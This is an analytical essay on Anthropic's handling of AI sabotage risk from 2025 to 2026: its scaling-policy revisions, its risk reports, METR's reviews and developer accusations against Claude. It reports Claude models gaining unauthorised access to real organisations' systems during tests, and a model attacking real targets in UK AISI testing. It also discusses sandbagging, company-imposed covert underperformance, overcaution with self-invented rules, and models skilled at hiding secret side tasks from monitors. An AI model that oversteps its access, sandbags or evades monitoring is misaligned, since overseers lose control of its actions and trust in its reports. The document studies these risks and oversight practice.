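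In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered misalignment that people or AI models deliberately engineer, for example by training a hidden loyalty into a model. It judged this risk low because it would be hard to build in a capable backdoor that escaped the company's checks, and because few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe, which would rarely serve their own interests. One reader who worked through the argument found it unsatisfying.

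Both reasons apply better to a rogue employee than to the people in charge. An employee has to get past the company's checks, but the company's leaders decide what those checks are and who sees the results. The leaders may also act out of self-interest, because a model that secretly favoured its maker could bring it a great deal of money and influence. The company could cause a catastrophe this way without intending to.

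The August report also improves on the 2025 report by defining misalignment according to what a reasonable person would object to, rather than what the developer intended. Behaviour that the company had ordered could therefore count as misaligned.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic had already directed a model to underperform in June 2026, though in a far milder way than secretly influencing a government. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of the same model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. At release, these included limits on how well it would help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialised chips.

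For sensitive requests in biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic let users see when a safeguard had taken effect. For AI development, it did not. According to the system card, quoted by Breunig, Fable 5 would go on answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by

- modifying the prompt, which is the text the model receives
- using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
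- using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

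The hidden limits lasted two days. On 10 June, Anthropic promised to make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2026). Fable 5 would now pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Anthropic also revised the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the others. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

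Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He thought this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing, but a competitor could combine Claude's help with its own work and overtake Anthropic. He was right, though, to object that the burden was one-sided. Anthropic restricted other people's AI research while using Claude for its own, although in 2025 it had identified its own use as a major source of the risk.

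Under the 2025 definition, none of this was sabotage, because Fable 5 was doing what Anthropic intended. To the researcher, it looked the same as sandbagging, since the model did worse work than it could and presented it as normal. The policy also made real sandbagging harder for outsiders to detect, because anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research during those two days and found it strangely weak could have been measuring the effect of Anthropic's safeguards.

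### The accusations of November 2026

Five months later, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, an AI developer and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X on 24 November that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post had nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built a tool that sent such research to OpenAI or Google models instead.

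On 27 November, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had trained the one built with Claude for 24,000 steps and the one built with Google's Gemini Neon for 4,000. He presented the comparison as evidence that Claude had held his project back. He then had Gemini Neon inspect his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that one of his tools ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes.

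Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Claude als Saboteur?* that the company had issued no formal statement, but that Arbus wrote on its behalf. Arbus said that Claude makes mistakes that other AI agents can find, and that many of the reports looked like overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and then follows them too strictly. He said this also happened outside machine learning. He called the hidden limits of June a mistake, and blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card.

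Arbus also pointed to a limit Anthropic had announced with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. While training the model behind both, Anthropic had held back the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Both performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 5.5 at work such as improving the design of language models or the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic said the limit did not affect ordinary programming or traditional machine learning research, and that the company did not alter the restricted skills while people were using the model.

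This is fairer than the June policy. Users could know about the limit before they paid, and the limit also applies to Anthropic's own staff when they use these models, which partly answers Howard's objection. But the company may have other models without the limit. Cornelißen also pointed out that Anthropic can't rule out side effects in work that users regard as ordinary machine learning.

### Telling a restriction from sabotage

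In all of these cases a developer may get worse work from Claude than expected, but the cause is different each time.

| Cause | Who chose it | What the user can see | Sabotage under the 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | Anthropic | Nothing in the answer itself | No |
| Switch to an older model | Anthropic | A notice | No |
| Limits in the training of Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | A general announcement | No |
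| Overcaution or ordinary error | Nobody | Often only the finished work | No |
| Deliberately bad work on a competitor's research | The model | Possibly nothing | Yes, if it adds significantly to the risk of a catastrophe |

The public evidence for the last of these is poor. Astropulse compared two projects that may have differed in many ways, and relied on a competitor's model to judge Claude's work. Breunig had seen screenshots and anecdotes but no complete records or experiments that others could repeat. He warned that a confession from a model proves little, because models tend to apologise to angry users even when the work is good. In his own experiments, Claude had changed several variables at once after an offhand remark, without telling him. GPT and GLM models had caused him similar trouble, and instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed it.

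The one experiment that attracted attention also weakened the accusation. After the researcher Xinya Du corrected it, the gap shrank to 7 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, according to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026). The model had also written about a quarter more code, which one would not expect if it were holding back.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints from several kinds of use, including AI research. A limit on AI research can't explain failures in unrelated projects, but overcaution and ordinary mistakes could.

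Anthropic's own test results leave some room for doubt. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points out that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests, according to its system card. Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model, so its users could well have met the same problem. Anyone who checks can see that no experiment took place, so quitting is not the hidden damage that Schirano and Astropulse described. But the figure alone doesn't show whether the model quit because of overcaution, the limits in its training or some reluctance of its own.

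Anthropic reported that its monitoring of the earlier Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. The company also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks. The monitoring results are therefore less reassuring than the same results would have been for Opus 4, which could hardly keep a secret task out of its reasoning.

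Researchers could test these explanations by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same tasks many times, both inside and outside AI research. Programmers who didn't know which model had done the work would then check it for harmful changes. If the training limit was responsible, Fable 5.2 would lose its advantage mainly in the areas Anthropic named. If the cause was overcaution, it would appear in long tasks of every kind. If the model was sabotaging AI research, its work there would contain more harmful changes than equally difficult work elsewhere, and those changes would be hard to explain as mistakes. The best comparison would be with a version of Fable 5.2 trained without the limit, which only Anthropic could provide.

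## Whether the duty held as models neared the threshold

Anthropic could easily promise to write an affirmative case while Claude Opus 4 was its best model, because Opus 4 plainly could not do a junior researcher's job. Because its successors came much closer to being able to, Anthropic's actions from November 2025 onwards are better evidence of how it treats this duty than anything it had written before.

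### A report for every stronger model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it still placed the model below the AI research threshold, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out that models had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the next such model, the reports would "meet the AI R&D-4 RSP standard", the standard for an affirmative case.

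Anthropic took on the main work of the duty without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, which is some of the best evidence for the company's reading of its own policy. It could have kept deciding that each model fell just short, and outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. The extra work was modest, since the company had practised on Opus 4 and already had ASL-3 security in place. The promise was also weaker than a rule in the RSP, because Anthropic could drop it without a board vote or a changelog entry.

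### The report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic kept the promise on 10 February 2026. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, and Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible", almost the same words it had used for Opus 4. The argument had four parts:

1. Models trained by the company's current methods are unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently.
2. The alignment audit found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
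3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit.
4. It has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out long plans, so ambitious harm would be very difficult under the company's monitoring.

Anthropic based the first claim largely on its experience with Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without any sign of a hidden goal. It admitted that this argument would not work for every future model, because it requires a well-known predecessor that is similar and not much weaker.

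The company also argued that its training gave the model little reason to seek power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training environment and score how strongly it might encourage power-seeking, from 0 to 100. The grader failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic had no satisfactory definition of a safely narrow environment, so the scores are the impression of one model, the predecessor of the one under examination.

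METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement concerned the audit. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the audit had missed, which suggested there might be more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a review, but a company can't have it when it decides whether to release a model. The record was also incomplete, because Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test in January. That incident doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use, but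 an absence of known incidents is weak evidence unless someone has searched for them thoroughly.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy the report was written to satisfy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

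The policy finally gave sabotage its own entry, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. It applies if such a system could plausibly and irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For these systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that no such sabotage will happen. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular risk reports. It also expects to meet the recommendation, but doesn't guarantee it.

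| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about misaligned models | An affirmative case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Risk reports that state the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | Replaced |
| What triggers it | A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Nothing: reports come at regular intervals | Replaced |
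| Security once AI doubles the pace of progress | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, with protection against top state attackers as an industry recommendation | Weakened |
| Halting | Restrict use and further training if ASL-3 safeguards are inadequate | Delay in two competitive situations | Mostly dropped |
| Regular reporting | Reports on notably more capable models, with public summaries | A public report on all released models every three to six months | Expanded |
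| Outside review | A yearly check on procedure | The same check, plus a review of the substance in some cases | Kept and expanded |

The new arrangement fixes some faults in the old one. A duty triggered by the ability to replace a researcher might have come too late, since the work on Opus 4 had already shown that models below the threshold could carry out simple sabotage. Regular reports don't depend on anyone admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. They must also cover any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones, including any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised public summaries only for models it released.

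Anthropic dropped the requirement to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. It can report that the risk is high and still satisfy the policy if it explains why it believes the benefits to the world are greater. In its pilot report, the company had assumed that its own success lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. If it makes the same assumption when it weighs benefits, it can justify accepting more risk to stay in the lead.

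Anthropic also changed the promise it made with Opus 4.5. That promise used Opus 4.5 as the fixed point of comparison, so nearly every later frontier model would have needed its own sabotage report. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compares a new model with those in the latest risk report and can discuss any significant advance in a system card. A series of small improvements might therefore get no separate analysis, though the next regular report would have to cover them.

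### Competitors and the promise to stop

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's rules applied unless a careless competitor gave it a reason to relax them. Version 3.0 reverses this default and commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in only two situations, both involving models that could at least double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily wait until it has.

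Neither situation resembles the 2026 market, where several companies with uneven safeguards were competing closely. The conditions also require good evidence about other companies' private work, so Anthropic has not promised to wait when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Version 3.0 says of this danger that "this situation has not yet arisen". That weakens Holden Karnofsky's defence that the policy had always allowed for revising key commitments if other developers did not follow. Anthropic removed the rule before a competitor's conduct forced it to use the old exception. Keeping the rule and invoking the exception, with its conditions, when it was needed would have been more faithful to the old text.

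Version 3.0 adds one real check. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that others are creating the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Previously, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only had to inform them.

Anthropic did not technically break its promise of an affirmative case, because by its own account no model had triggered it, but it withdrew the promise when the trigger was getting close. The critics had predicted this, and the excuse that the rule was badly designed is harder to accept here because the company had just shown it could largely satisfy the rule. But a company trying to escape scrutiny would probably not have committed itself to regular public reports on all its released models.

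### Changing the research threshold

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold for models that could replace a junior researcher. It kept the higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and then reworded it twice in less than five months.

In version 3.1, from 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. The two can differ a great deal, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said on its website that the clarification did not significantly change the substance, while in the policy's changelog it referred to "some substantive changes".

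Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in part because of the automation of research. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

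Anthropic's own example of normal progress is a ninefold increase a year in effective scale, made up of three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Twice that rate would be two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because it fits two years' progress into one (3 × 3 = 9). This would still not meet the threshold under the July wording, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may stay steady.

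This is a coherent definition of runaway progress but a poor guide to sabotage, because a model that does half of a company's research has the same opportunities to corrupt it whether or not the field is speeding up. The separate entry for sabotage, which Anthropic had renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by July, partly makes up for this. But the research threshold still determines when outside review is required and when the promises about delay apply.

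METR had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning about this risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it completely. METR also doubted evidence from surveys like those Anthropic used, because its own research had found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated.

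Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, found the new wording of the research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. He was troubled by how easily developers change such rules. The original idea, he wrote, was to agree in advance that if one thing happened, the company would do another. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to loosen its rules, because otherwise it would write only weak ones. But he thinks a change should need a much stronger justification than it does now, especially when the rule is about to apply. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think that crossing it "should not count", and to accept real disadvantages from doing so. He no longer takes these policies literally. He expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has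 crossed no threshold.

### How much of the work Claude does

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In an October securities filing, the company put the share for September at over 90 per cent. It also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so it may be imprecise, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

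Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 provides a standard for judging these figures. It described harmful impact as very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It called such impact "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though the danger would then also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. A company whose models lead a quarter of its research has moved some way from the first case towards the second. The percentages don't show how far, because that depends on what "under human supervision" means in practice.

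In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company's own measurements showed its models' abilities growing at an increasing rate, but not fast enough to meet the RSP's definition.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had wide access to private data, and it disagreed with Anthropic on the kind of judgement that the policy leaves to the company.

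Readers have little chance of settling the disagreement. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have produced a clear answer.

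The August report and METR's review don't settle whether Anthropic's models reached the old threshold, because the current policy doesn't require the company to decide whether they could do an entry-level researcher's job. According to thezvi, an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether models can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Although the score doesn't directly show whether Model 2 could "fully automate" that work, it suggests that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic would have found it very hard to argue that its best model was far below the threshold, and under version 2.2 that would have been enough to require an affirmative case.

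### Access to real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its own records in response. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

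The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, but it missed some. While gathering material for METR in August, the company found another set, which included the January incident with the early Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In its instructions, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic ran the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that its released models have.

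Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2 per cent of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. This makes it less likely that a fifth incident of the same kind went unnoticed. However, the scan looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of misconduct, and the review relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

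On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed the separate incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during the institute's own tests. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error could not explain what happened.

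Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, criticised the company for telling Congress in a letter that incidents like these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retracted part of the letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. The second explanation is more convincing, because a well-behaved model that accidentally gains access to the open internet should still not break into anything.

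These incidents were not sabotage as the 2025 report defines it. Many of the models believed they were attacking practice targets, and the damage did not make a catastrophe more likely. The incidents still matter because Anthropic's case for low sabotage risk depends on noticing when a model does something wrong. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company began looking only after a competitor's disclosure. thezvi responded to Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring by asking, "are you sure you would notice?" Anthropic can answer that it probably watches its own coding agents more closely than it watched an outside partner's tests. But the lapse happened in safety testing, which is one of the activities a saboteur would most want to corrupt.

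### From "very low" to "low"

In April, before these incidents, Anthropic had judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It warned that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

In August the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's summary, the report's main claims add up to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain of them. thezvi agreed with the higher rating, and pointed out that the overall rating could not have been lower because one of the claims was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was "low".

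The argument still depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace in their writing. Anthropic listed the possibility that this claim was wrong as the argument's first limitation, followed by sudden changes as models grow and more evaluation awareness than it had detected. According to thezvi, the company also accepted that many of the other claims would fail if the first did. The case for Opus 4 had the same structure, but by 2026 the models were considerably stronger.

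The policy did not require Anthropic to do anything differently when the rating went up. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly and had no plan to release Model 2. Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse but does little about sabotage because, as Anthropic has said since 2025, a substantial share of the catastrophic risk comes from its own use of its models. thezvi thought Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or just specialised for internal work.

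Still, the policy led Anthropic to disclose a powerful model that it wasn't selling and to publicly give itself a worse rating than before. The affirmative case would not necessarily have led to these disclosures, and version 2.2 did not explicitly require Anthropic to publish either one.

### Who reviews the reports

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, though the board or the Trust can also declare a report significantly redacted. Version 3.2, from 29 April, lets the Trust demand an outside review of any risk report and requires Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. According to thezvi, the Trust had not demanded an outside review of the August report.

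METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

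Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions. When the RSP requires a formal review, reviewers must be free to publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company's conduct. Voluntary reviews lack that protection, so a reader who sees only favourable reviews can't know whether Anthropic suppressed an unfavourable one.

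The terms had improved by November. METR saw extensive private data for the reviews it published on November 5, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei had also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The RSP bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with its staff, but it doesn't bar friends of staff.

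Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it doesn't follow that METR is not a meaningful check. METR can make mistakes public, as it did with the training pressure on Opus 4 and again with the disputed threshold in November. This check is weaker than a regulator's, and it fails if Anthropic stops cooperating.

### What Anthropic has given up

The critics mainly predicted that Anthropic would sacrifice safety when it became expensive. In October, Calvin listed the new RSP among nine criticisms of Anthropic, along with its $500 billion in compute deals. He also criticised the separate compliance framework, which he said had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. That would be the most important gap in the framework where sabotage is concerned.

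Amodei replied that Anthropic's costly safety measures of the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list, and defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's examples included the strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos, a dispute with the US defence department and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these steps had cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled it to act. The examples refute the idea that commercial interest always wins at Anthropic. However, most have little to do with sabotage, and none shows the company keeping an expensive promise about sabotage that it wanted to escape.

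A better test of the duty came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic gave up time in a close race with no evident obligation to do so. Since version 3.1, the RSP has made clear that the company may pause even where its promises about competitors don't apply, and the delay looks like a use of that freedom. This supports Anthropic's claim that it will make sacrifices for safety even when no rule requires it. The delay doesn't restore the old duty, because an outsider who thought in October that Anthropic should pause could not have pointed to a promise that required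 it.

The delay probably did little to postpone danger. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The effect could be this small partly because smaller-scale research continued during the delay. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve its defences, and six weeks of extra work on security and alignment could be worth much more than three days. That depends on what the company did with the time, and it had not finished by early December.

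The part of the announcement most relevant to sabotage attracted less attention. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait would give a misaligned model less chance to influence its successor before anyone had examined the model closely. Two weeks is short compared with the seven months that the January incident went unnoticed. As announced, the wait covers only capabilities research, while the first two pathways in the 2025 report involve safety research.
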